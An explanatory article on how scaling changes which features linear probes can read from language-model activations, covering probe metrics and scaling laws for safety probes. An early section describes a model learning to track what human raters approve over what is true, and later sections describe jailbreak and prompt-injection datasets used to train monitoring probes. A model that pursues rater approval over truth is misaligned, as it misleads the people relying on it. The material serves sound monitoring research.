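# How scaling changes which features are linearly accessible in language models

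## Features, probes and the question of scale

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It represents the text as long lists of numbers, from which one can often recover the language of a passage, its length, and whether it is grammatical, states something true or asks for something harmful. Recovering some of these properties takes only a weighted sum of the numbers, with weights learned from a few hundred labelled examples. Others take far more examples or a more complicated decoder. A property is *linearly accessible* if a weighted sum can recover it, though this is a matter of degree.

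How linearly accessible a feature is depends on the model and changes as models grow. This matters to people who monitor deployed models, because a weighted sum of a model's activations takes very little compute and can be used to flag harmful requests. Linear accessibility may also affect what models learn. When a developer fine-tunes a model on a small set of examples, several properties of those examples can explain the labels equally well, and the model may come to rely on any one of them or a mixture. If models tend to rely on the most linearly accessible property, a small model and a large one could learn different things from the same data.

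### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of *layers*, each of which computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back. The running total at each token is the *residual stream*. Because layers add to the stream rather than replace it, information that an early layer computes, such as the text's language, can remain available many layers later, although a later layer can cancel it.

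*Activations* are the numbers in these vectors at a chosen layer for a particular text. They change with the text, unlike the model's *parameters*, or weights, which stay fixed after training. In most current language models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers often read the vector at the last token because it is the only one that can reflect the whole passage.

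### What a feature is and what a probe does

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives suitable definitions of features and linear probes. A *feature* is a function that assigns a number to every text, such as 1 if the text is a question and 0 if not. It depends only on the text, so it exists whether or not any model encodes it. A *linear probe* is a vector of weights, one per activation. To apply it, a researcher multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the products. For a yes-or-no feature, the researcher then checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. The weights are found from labelled examples, without changing the model.

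Real probes are only slightly more complex than this. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested two designs, one of which is a logistic regression on the last token at a single layer. On a model with 7 billion parameters, this probe has 3,584 weights.

Suppose a model has only two activations per text and encodes two features, Spanish and code. English prose is at the origin, Spanish adds the vector (4, 0), and code adds (1, 2). The code probe has weights (0, ½) and the language probe has weights (¼, −⅛).

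| Text | Activations | Code probe | Language probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prose | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| English code | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| Spanish prose | (4, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Spanish code | (5, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Both probes work perfectly because each is at right angles to the other feature's vector, even though the vectors for Spanish and code are not at right angles to each other. If the code probe were instead the code vector itself, (1, 2), English code would score 5 and Spanish prose would score 4, leaving little room for a threshold between them. Garg and colleagues call this leakage of one feature into another's probe "interference". It is harmless in this example, but it can cause errors in a real model, where passages scatter around these points and a great many features share a few thousand dimensions.

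Garg and colleagues also distinguish *linear representation* from *linear accessibility*, which people often treat as the same claim. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature vectors, as they are here. It does not guarantee linear accessibility, which means that a weighted sum of the activations can recover the features.

A third feature, "Spanish code or English prose", is 1 for the first and last rows of the table and 0 for the middle two. The two coordinates together determine its value, but no straight line puts (0, 0) and (5, 2) on one side and (1, 2) and (4, 0) on the other, because the segments joining the two pairs cross at their common midpoint, (2.5, 1). A linear probe therefore cannot read the feature even though the information is present, so a probe's failure does not show that a model lacks a feature. A probe's success shows that a later layer, or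 further training, could use the feature, but not that the model already uses it.

### Surface or abstract, intended or unintended

A *surface cue* is a feature determined by the form of the text, such as a particular word, capital letters, length or the language. An *abstract feature* holds across many surface forms. Truth is the standard example, since true sentences have no distinctive vocabulary or layout. Many features, such as a formal tone, fall between the two.

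The difference is easiest to see in datasets built to remove surface cues. Wu and Wei built theirs from *minimal pairs*, two examples that share all their text except the part that decides the label. One true statement in their truth dataset reads "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army", and its false twin replaces the Army with the Marine Corps. Neither phrase is a sign of falsehood in general. In their harm dataset, a request about printing passable twenty pound notes is paired with one about printing stage money. They also tracked words that kept appearing under only one label, and used those words under the other label in later pairs. Without such controls, a probe for harm may only detect alarming vocabulary. Wu and Wei found that in many public safety datasets the words alone are enough to predict the label, and probes get close to a perfect score with very few examples.

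A feature is *intended* if the designer wants the model to act on it. Any other feature that fits the training labels is unintended. The intended feature is often deep and the unintended one a shallow shortcut, but not always. Suppose a company wants a model to say what is true, and trains it on answers that human raters have approved. On most questions the raters know the answer, so "what is true" and "what the rater will approve" match the same replies. They differ when a rater is mistaken. A rater who believes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, for example, will mark down a correct answer.

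The unintended feature here is "what the rater will approve", which is abstract and not signaled by any word or format. To track it, a model has to represent what people believe and what pleases them, which is arguably harder than knowing about lightning. If larger models make abstract features more accessible, that helps the designer against shortcuts based on vocabulary and length. It would not obviously help against this one, because scale may make both truth and approval easier to read.

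### Training data that leave the question open

*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples to teach it a particular task or style. Unlike probing, it changes the model's parameters.

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells computer code from ordinary prose. All the code to hand has Spanish comments and Spanish variable names, and all the prose is English. The developer fine-tunes a model to answer X for the code and Y for the prose, and it soon gets every example right. This is an *ambiguous training set*: "code or prose" and "Spanish or English" predict the labels equally well, and no amount of testing on similar examples will reveal which one the model has learned. A *conflict case* will. Give the model Spanish prose, or English code, and the two features call for different answers. (Researchers who ran this very test found that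 the model went by language.)

Neither feature is especially abstract. Language is the unintended feature only because the developer wanted a code detector. For someone building a language detector from the same files, code would be the unintended feature. *Misgeneralization* occurs when a model behaves competently on new inputs but follows the unintended feature. For example, the model might sort Spanish from English without a mistake when the developer wanted it to detect code.

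The two-dimensional model shows how accessibility could determine which feature a probe learns. Suppose a probe is trained only on Spanish code at (5, 2) and English prose at (0, 0). The simplest probe uses the difference between these points, (5, 2), as its weights and the score of their midpoint, 14.5, as its threshold. Spanish prose scores 20, so the probe classifies it with the Spanish code, while English code scores 9 and is classified with the English prose. The probe has learned language rather than code because the Spanish vector is 4 units long and the code vector is only about 2.2.

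The model can grow in two ways. In the first, both vectors double in length. Each feature then stands out better from the scatter of real passages, so a probe trained on unambiguous data for either feature makes fewer errors. The probe trained on ambiguous data still sorts by language, because Spanish prose scores 80 and English code 36, with a threshold of 58. In the second, only the code vector grows, from (1, 2) to (1, 6). The threshold becomes 30.5, Spanish prose scores 20 and English code 41, so the probe now sorts by code. The first kind of growth improves the *absolute accessibility* of both features but leaves their *relative standing* unchanged. Only the second changes which feature the probe learns from the ambiguous data. A finding that some abstract feature gets easier to read with size therefore does not by itself show that larger models generalize differently.

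The causal chain under study has three links: scale changes how accessible each feature is, accessibility influences which feature fine-tuning picks up when the data leave the choice open, and that choice determines the model's behaviour on new inputs. The middle link needs the most care. A probe works with fixed activations, whereas fine-tuning can change the layers that produce them, and so can in principle strengthen a feature that a probe on the original model would barely detect. Only experiments can settle how well results from the toy probe carry over to fine-tuning.

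### Scale and capability

"Scale" can refer to any of three quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of training data (usually measured in tokens), and *compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb estimates compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens needs about 4 × 10²² operations. By this rule, a model ten times larger trained on a tenth of the data needs the same compute, but there is no reason to expect the two models to have equally accessible features.

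Probing studies mostly vary parameter count. Wu and Wei, for example, define model size by parameters and compare seven Qwen2.5 models that range from 0.5 to 72 billion. When models in a family share the same training data, compute rises with parameter count, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

*Capability*, meaning what a model can do, is distinct from compute, because developers can raise it at constant compute with better algorithms or data. The research group Epoch AI accounts for such gains with *effective compute*, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year, but this rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to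 300-fold a year. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, so even at the low end the compute needed would halve each year.

Much of the gain may come from data quality, which token counts don't measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. They warn that the advantage of better data may shrink in larger models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. Still, different data could plausibly change which features a model of any size encodes well.

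Compute has become a poor guide to the capability of frontier models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of *pretraining loss* in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), Kaplan explains that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years, so total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

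Pretraining loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically the same pretraining loss, 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's index of combined benchmarks rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of such gaps, and most probing studies take their measurements before that stage of training. All 20 of the models that Wu and Wei probed are base models. A trend across base models of increasing size is evidence about the effect of parameter count, and perhaps of compute. Applying it to a newer model that is more capable but no larger requires assuming that better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning shift accessibility in the same direction that size does.

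## Measuring accessibility in models of different sizes

Common measures of how easy a feature is to read can rank the same two features in opposite orders. Comparing models of different sizes is even harder, because a probe on a larger model has wider activations and more layers to draw on, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Accuracy and AUROC

*Accuracy* is the share of held-out texts that a probe classifies correctly. It depends on the classification threshold and on how common each class is. If 5% of requests are harmful, a probe that labels every request harmless is 95% accurate. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold or on class frequencies. It is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random text with the feature than to a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and Wei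 report *probe error*, which is one minus the AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

Both measures capture a probe's performance after training on a given number of labels, but not how hard that performance was to reach.

### The mass-mean probe

Logistic regression searches for the weights that best fit the labels. A *mass-mean probe* instead uses the *activation difference* as its weights: θ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of texts that have the feature and μ₀ is the average for texts that lack it. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used such probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They first subtracted the average activation for the token they were probing, so that the probe could not rely on whether that token was a full stop or a question mark. They then classified each sentence by the sign of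 its score.

In the two-dimensional example of Spanish and code, the mass-mean probe for code is the code vector, (1, 2), which barely separates English code from Spanish prose. Other prominent features can therefore interfere with mass-mean probes, while logistic regression can learn to avoid this interference. If logistic regression detects a feature well but a mass-mean probe does not, the feature is accessible but its direction overlaps with another feature's.

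A mass-mean probe is unlikely to overfit its training data, and the length of its vector is one measure of how prominent the feature is. Lengths from two different models are not directly comparable, however. If every activation in a model doubled, the vector's length would double too, but the feature would be no easier to read. Dividing each length by the spread of the model's activations along the same direction makes the comparison fair.

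### Labels needed

Another approach is to fix a target error and count the labelled examples a probe needs to reach it. On Wu and Wei's truth dataset, a probe that reads every layer at every token needed about 310,000 labels to reach an error of 0.20 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, and 480 on the largest. Some models have no count for stricter targets, since probes on the four smallest never reached an error of 0.10 with a million labels. The count also doesn't fall steadily with size. The probe on the 32-billion-parameter model needed 4,700 labels to reach 0.20, more than twice as many as the probe on the 14-billion-parameter model.

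Wu and Wei also fitted a *halfway point* for each model, the number of labels at which a probe's error is halfway between chance and the lowest error it can reach on that model. It fell from 8,177 labels for the smallest model to 243 for the largest. The error at the halfway point differs between models, and by their fitted curve it is about 0.34 in the smallest and 0.28 in the largest. A study that reports only the number of labels needed to reach the halfway point can therefore mislead readers about the number needed to reach a fixed error, and vice versa.

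### Online codelength

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a measure that combines a probe's final quality and speed of learning in one number. Suppose Alice and Bob both have a model's activations for *n* texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits for that label, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct but large when it is confident and wrong.

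At the start they have no probe. They agree on a design, a training procedure and a random seed, and divide the labels into blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on. Alice sends the first block without any compression, at log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the second block. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the third block, and continue to the end. The *online codelength* is the total:

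L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels of block i + 1)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks assigns to the true labels of the next block. Alice never sends the probe's weights, because Bob can train an identical probe himself.

In a simplified example, two yes-or-no features, A and B, have 1,600 labels each, and each probe's confidence always matches its accuracy. Encoding a label then takes 1 bit when the probe is 50% accurate, 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.29 bits at 95%.

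| Labels sent | Probe accuracy, A | Bits, A | Probe accuracy, B | Bits, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | no probe | 100 | no probe | 100 |
| 101–200 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 95% | 57 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 95% | 115 | 80% | 289 |
| 801–1,600 | 95% | 229 | 90% | 375 |
| Total | | 548 | | 1,037 |

Suppose that after training on all 1,600 labels, both probes reach 95% accuracy. The two features are equally accessible by that measure, but B's code is almost twice as long. If Bob had started with the finished probe, either set of labels would have taken 458 bits to send. The extra bits, 90 for A and 579 for B, are needed because the probe has to learn the feature. Researchers often report *compression*, the length of the uncompressed code divided by the online codelength. Here it is 2.9 for A and 1.5 for B.

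Voita and Titov found a case where accuracy ranks two sets of tags in the wrong order. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for part-of-speech tags and for tags they had assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. At the lowest layer, the probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. The codelength, however, was much shorter for the real tags, at about 173,000 bits compared with 302,000. Across ten probe designs, accuracy at this layer ranked the two sets of tags wrongly in eight, and codelength in none. They also tried a second code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights, and its results agreed with those of the first.

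Codelengths are only comparable for the same texts, labels and blocks. On a long dataset, codelength behaves like final accuracy. If A and B had 160,000 labels each and both probes stayed at 95% accuracy after the first 1,600, their total codes would differ by about 1%, because the bits used during early learning would be a small share of the total.

The random seed of the model matters too. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, measured compression in 25 versions of the language model BERT, which differ only in their random seeds, and in 25 document-search models that they trained from them. Search training made a person's gender more extractable from a biography, but the gain ranged from 9% to 47% depending on the seed. Developers usually release one model of each size, so a small difference between neighbouring sizes may be luck. (Lovering and colleagues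 used codelength to predict which feature a model picks up in fine-tuning.)

### Why probing can only measure ease

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a larger model's activations cannot, in the strict sense, contain more information about grammar or truth. A model computes its activations from the text alone, and by the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on the text can add information about a label. If no two texts produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption, one could in principle recover the text from them, so the activations lose no information either. The raw text, a small model's activations and a large model's activations then carry exactly the same information about any feature.

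The theorem is consistent with larger models having learned more facts. It implies only that the difference appears in how easy a feature is to extract. For example, a model can identify which branch of the military Bruce Darnell served in only if it has learned something about him. But information in the theorem's sense is whatever an ideal decoder could extract, and an ideal decoder already has Darnell's service record. A probe trained on a few hundred labels doesn't, so it can succeed only if the model has already represented the branch in a form the probe can read.

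The argument applies only to the activations at all tokens together, and it assumes unlimited numerical precision. Many probes use the single vector at the last token, which can lose information.

Pimentel and colleagues argued, against common practice, that researchers who want to estimate the information in a representation should use the strongest probe they can build, because any weaker one underestimates it. On this view, there is no difference between a representation that encodes a feature and a probe that has learned the task. They also called for a formal definition of *ease of extraction*, which is the quantity needed to study how model size changes accessibility. Limiting the probe makes sense for that purpose.

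Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, offered such a definition. An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to prefer some explanations of its data over others. They treat the representation and the probe together as one learner, and ask how well it suits a task before it has seen any labels. The measure is the Bayesian *evidence*, the probability of the correct labels averaged over all settings of the probe's weights *w*, with each setting counted according to its prior plausibility:

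p(labels | texts) = ∫ p(labels | texts, w) p(w) dw

The evidence is highest for the simplest probe that still explains the data. A simpler probe never gives the correct labels much probability, while a more flexible one could produce almost any labels, so it gives each possible set very little.

The evidence is the probability of the whole sequence of labels, which is the product of the probability of each label given those before it. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of an online code that updates the probe after every label, the form of code that *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes. On this view, a short code for truth means that the model's activations predispose a learner towards truth, so codelength might also be informative about fine-tuning.

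Immer and colleagues chose the best probe for each representation, from linear probes to networks with two hidden layers. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat trained representations. For most tasks about single words or pairs of words, the best probe was not linear. They conclude that "linear" and "easy to extract" are different properties, and that a study limited to linear probes can mislead.

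A serious objection to measuring only linear accessibility is that a larger model might encode a feature in a form that a small neural network reads easily but a linear probe reads poorly. Wu and Wei found little sign of this, at least for truth. Replacing the linear probe with a network of 256 hidden units changed the AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 base models.

### Wider activations

Each token has 896 activations in the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 8,192 in the largest. A linear probe with *d* weights and a threshold can fit any labels on *d* + 1 texts, unless their activation vectors all lie on one hyperplane. It could therefore fit random labels for 897 texts on the smallest model and 8,193 on the largest, so accuracy on the training texts is not useful for comparing the two.

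Testing on new texts removes most of this problem. Some of it remains because words recur, so a probe that has memorized a tag for each word will do well on new sentences made of the same words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this with a *control task*, in which every word in the vocabulary receives a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can get these tags right only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

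On part-of-speech tagging in ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is only 4.5 points, against 26.0 for the linear probe, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first. Models of different sizes could differ in the same way, so a comparison needs to include the control for every size and layer.

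*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the answer to this problem, but selectivity has a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probing method that uses a trained prompt instead of a classifier. The method ranked worst on selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't help a probe predict the random tags in the control task. A representation that makes word identity easy to read does help, so a high control score may reflect the model as well as the probe.

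A simpler check is to shuffle the labels among the training texts and fit the probe again. Li and Kim fitted such null probes for each of their tests and required the real probe to beat them by at least five percentage points. They chose this margin by probing sentence pairs just before the word that makes one of them ungrammatical, where there is no error to detect. Those probes scored from 2.6 points below the null probes to 1.7 points above them.

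*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) divides a probe's error by the average error from ten shuffles of the labels, and subtracts the result from one. A score of 0 means the probe does no better than it would with shuffled labels, and 1 means it makes no errors, whatever the model's baseline.

Shuffling labels can also control for one particular cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would let it recover the correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early steps worked more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success but removed any other link between activations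 and success. All 50 probes trained on the real labels beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. Researchers could control for text length or language in the same way, by shuffling labels only among texts of the same length or in the same language.

None of these checks separates what the model learned in training from what its architecture provides. Even an untrained network mixes information from neighbouring words, and a wider one gives a probe more random mixtures to use. Probing an untrained model of the same size controls for these effects. Voita and Titov ran this control on ELMo by replacing all weights above its lowest layer with random ones. In part-of-speech tagging, accuracy at the next layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the codelength rose from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The codelength for the lowest layer, which represents each word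 without context, was 462,000 bits, so random mixing of context accounts for more than half of the improvement over single words.

The number of probe weights is unlikely to explain the trend for truth. Wu and Wei's all-layer probe has 21,504 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,360 on the largest. Extra weights alone should increase the number of labels needed, but the half-way point fell. The number of layers does not explain the trend either. In three pairs of models with the same number of layers but different sizes, the larger model had lower error on average over six tasks, by about as much as expected from its parameter count. Width is harder to rule out because it rises steadily with model size. Wu and Wei's fit across five model families is almost as good with width in place of parameter count.

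### The best layer moves

The best layer for reading a given feature may be at a different depth in a large model than in a small one, so comparing models at a fixed layer can confuse a change in location with a change in accessibility. Wu and Wei read truth from every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models and found that the best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way up. Reading the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 in the smallest model but only 0.018 in the largest, so a study that used only the last layer would have exaggerated how much size helps.

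Li and Kim read only the final hidden layer in all 25 of their models, which range from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their positive findings are still valid, but this choice could explain part of the differences between model sizes.

The usual remedy is to try several layers and keep the best. But the best of 80 layers will look better than the best of 24 even if all of them are equally good, because there are more chances for a lucky result. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on separate data and trying the same number of relative depths in each model. For most models, Wu and Wei chose the layer for their last-token probe from five depths.

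### Ceilings

An AUROC can't exceed 1, so improvements have to shrink as a probe gets better. A trend can look as if it has levelled off even though the error is still falling by the same proportion at each step. Wu and Wei therefore plot the error on a logarithmic scale, where equal proportional reductions appear as equal distances.

How gains are measured matters most when comparing two features. Suppose that in a larger model, the AUROC for a surface cue rises from 0.98 to 0.99, and the AUROC for an abstract feature rises from 0.70 to 0.80. The abstract feature gained ten times as much AUROC, but its error (1 − AUROC) fell by only a third, while the surface cue's error halved. Whether abstract features gain more with model size can therefore depend on whether gains are measured as the increase in AUROC or the proportional reduction in error. The number of labels needed to reach the same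 error, or the codelength on datasets of the same size, at least measures both features in a common unit.

Label errors also limit the accuracy that a probe can be measured to have. If 5% of the test labels in each class are wrong, a probe that always predicts the true class will still have a measured error of about 0.05. When error is plotted on a logarithmic scale, this limit makes the feature look as if it has stopped improving.

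### Labels that leak through vocabulary

If the words alone are enough to predict the label, a probe on a small model will do nearly as well as one on a large model, and the feature will seem equally accessible at every size. Training a classifier on word counts, without a language model, tests for this directly. Wu and Wei found this problem in public safety datasets using such a classifier, which reached an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on 14 of them. Their all-layer probe on a 7-billion-parameter model had a median AUROC of 0.90 on those datasets with only 32 labels, which leaves little room to see an effect of size.

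Minimal pairs are meant to remove surface cues, but some remain. One kind of statement in the truth dataset gives a person's first name, as in "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi". The false version replaces "Gen'ichi" with "Angelo", so a reader can identify the true version by comparing the spelling of the names. A classifier given only the text reached an AUROC of 0.85 on these statements, which Wu and Wei kept in the test set.

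### Present, accessible and used

A feature can be *present* in a model's activations, *linearly accessible* in them, or *used* by the model, and each claim requires different evidence. Showing that a feature is present requires only a decoder, however complex, that predicts it better than chance on new texts. Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies that this standard is close to trivial to meet with the activations of a whole passage. Showing that a feature is linearly accessible requires a linear probe that succeeds on new texts after training on few labels, and that clearly outperforms probes trained on shuffled labels or on an untrained model's activations.

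Neither result shows that the model uses the feature. To show that, a researcher has to change the feature in the activations, while changing as little else as possible, and see whether the output changes. The researcher can add the activation difference to the model's activations as it runs, or remove the feature's direction from them.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues ran such a test on their document-search models. Gender was highly extractable from the models' vectors, and the models where it was more extractable did better on questions that seem to require it. The models also performed differently on questions about women and questions about men. This difference remained when the researchers removed the gender information from the vectors, and they suspect that it comes from the questions or the documents instead. However, a removal method that erases only what a linear probe can read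 may leave the feature in a form that a later, nonlinear step can still use.

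## Abstract features become easier to read as models grow

Most of the abstract features measured across model sizes are easier to read in larger models. The rate of improvement varies widely between features and model families, and a few features improve up to about a billion parameters and then hardly change. The most detailed evidence comes from Wu and Wei, whose main comparisons vary size within a family. Several other studies pool models from different families, so training data and architecture change along with size.

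### Six safety features

Two of the six datasets that Wu and Wei built contain single statements, true or false, and single requests, harmful or harmless. The other four make the feature depend on context:

- **Sycophancy.** A user makes a claim and the assistant agrees, in identical words whether the claim is true or false. The feature is whether the assistant has agreed with something false.
- **Policy violation.** The content stays the same and the rule changes. For example, a request for help hacking into a former partner's account appears once with a clause on cybercrime and once with a clause on physical harm. A probe that reads only how harmful the content is will fail, because both versions contain the same content.
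- **Jailbreak.** The harmful or harmless request sits inside text meant to make a model comply, such as a role-play persona. In a fifth of the examples the request itself is in a simple code, such as leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits.
- **Prompt injection.** The request arrives in an email, a web page or other data that an AI agent reads.

The researchers trained their last-token probe and their all-layer probe on each model. The all-layer probe gives each token a score, smooths the scores and keeps the highest. They trained each probe ten times, with the number of labels increasing from 32 to a million, and tested it on the same 36,000 examples each time.

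### The size law

With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error on truth falls from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.056 on the largest (72 billion). If both error and size are on logarithmic scales, the seven models lie close to a straight line, which is the signature of a power law:

E(N) = A × N^(−α)

E(N) is the error that a probe reaches with plentiful labels on a model with N billion parameters. Wu and Wei call this error the floor. A is the floor at one billion parameters, and α sets how steeply it falls as N grows. For truth in Qwen2.5, A is 0.147 and α is 0.216, so each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.216), or about 0.86. Halving the error requires a model about 25 times larger.

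The error fell with size in every one of the 30 combinations of task and model family, for both kinds of probe. The rate depends on the task. For the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5:

| Task | Error multiplier per doubling | Labels to reach 0.15 error, 0.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.75 | 3,200 | 330 | 36 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | 210,000 | 1,400 | 440 |
| Truth | 0.86 | not reached | 16,000 | 790 |
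| Jailbreak | 0.87 | not reached | 61,000 | 1,400 |
| Prompt injection | 0.88 | 30,000 | 1,600 | 79 |
| Policy violation | 0.89 | not reached | 11,000 | 2,800 |

General harm is the easiest feature to read at every model size, which may be partly due to vocabulary. Despite the effort to balance the words, of about 523,000 pairs, 7,377 more had "never" only in the harmful request than had it only in the harmless one. Policy violation improves most slowly, with an exponent of only 0.04 in one model family. Its labels combine human votes, listed categories and language model outputs, so label errors may explain some of the slow improvement.

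The truth result might only reflect that larger models know more facts. The sycophancy dataset partly tests this explanation, because it includes only facts that the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model judged correctly, accepting the true statement and rejecting the false one. If greater knowledge fully explained the trend, the trend should be flatter on this dataset, but the error falls faster than it does for truth. The test is imperfect because the small model probably guessed some of these facts correctly. About one truth pair in eight passed the filter, and a model answering at random would pass one in four.

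In large models, a probe that reads one well-chosen layer at the last token does nearly as well as one that reads all layers across the whole passage. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC on truth is 0.08 higher than the last-token probe's on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest.

### Differences between families

All five families follow the size law for truth, but their slopes are very different. The third column shows how much larger a model would have to be to halve the error if its family's trend continued.

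| Family | Error multiplier per doubling | Growth needed to halve the error | Sizes probed | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 5.5× | 4 | 12 |
| Gemma-4 | 0.79 | 8× | 4 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 | 25× | 7 | 147 |
| OLMo-3 | 0.89 | 54× | 2 | 4.4 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.93 | about 780× | 3 | 3.6 |

The last two rows are weak evidence. To test how much the slope depends on the range of model sizes, Wu and Wei refitted the law to every run of adjacent Qwen2.5 models. Pairs of neighbours gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57, so in one pair the larger model was slightly harder to read. The exponent settled near its final value only once a run covered four sizes and about a tenfold range. With this probe, the slopes for OLMo-3 and Ministral-3 are within the scatter that such short runs produce. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are outside it, so truth seems to become readable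 faster with size in those families than in Qwen2.5.

### The label law

The second law adds the number of training labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is at chance. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches its floor, E(N). The constant B, about 3,400 for truth in Qwen2.5, sets how many labels this takes. The fraction reaches one half at D = B/√N labels, the halfway point. Under this law, a model four times larger needs half as many labels to cover the same share of the distance from chance to its floor. The halfway points fitted separately to each Qwen2.5 model fall from about 8,200 labels to 240 as the models grow, which is close to this rate.

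For example, the Qwen2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters has a floor of 0.147 × 14.8^(−0.216), or 0.082. With 10,000 labels, the fraction is 3,427 / (3,427 + 10,000 × √14.8), which is also 0.082, by coincidence. The expected error is then 0.082 + 0.418 × 0.082, or about 0.116. This agrees with the measurements, in which the probe reached an error of 0.15 at about 3,700 labels and 0.10 at about 17,000.

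The constants were fitted to data that included that model, so the agreement is not a forecast. To make a real forecast, Wu and Wei fitted both laws to the four smallest Qwen2.5 models, with at most 10,000 labels each. They then looked for the model that could bring the error on truth down to 0.13 with the smallest product of parameters (in billions) and labels. The fitted laws predicted that the 7-billion model would need 14,900 labels, a product of 113,000, and that the 14-billion model, which had not yet been probed, would need 7,230, a product of 107,000. The larger model did have the smaller product, but the forecast for the 7-billion model was too optimistic, since it needed 16,000 labels to reach even 0.15.

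In 72 forecasts of the next model in a family, the size law predicted the error to within 0.02 of the measured value 72% of the time. But a miss of 0.02 is large when the error is 0.06, so relative misses are more informative. The law's median relative miss was 19%, compared with 26% for assuming that the next model would be no better than the last. The gap is small because neighbouring sizes differ so little. The law is more useful over a longer range. When fitted to the three Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, it predicted the errors of the two largest models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the no-change assumption.

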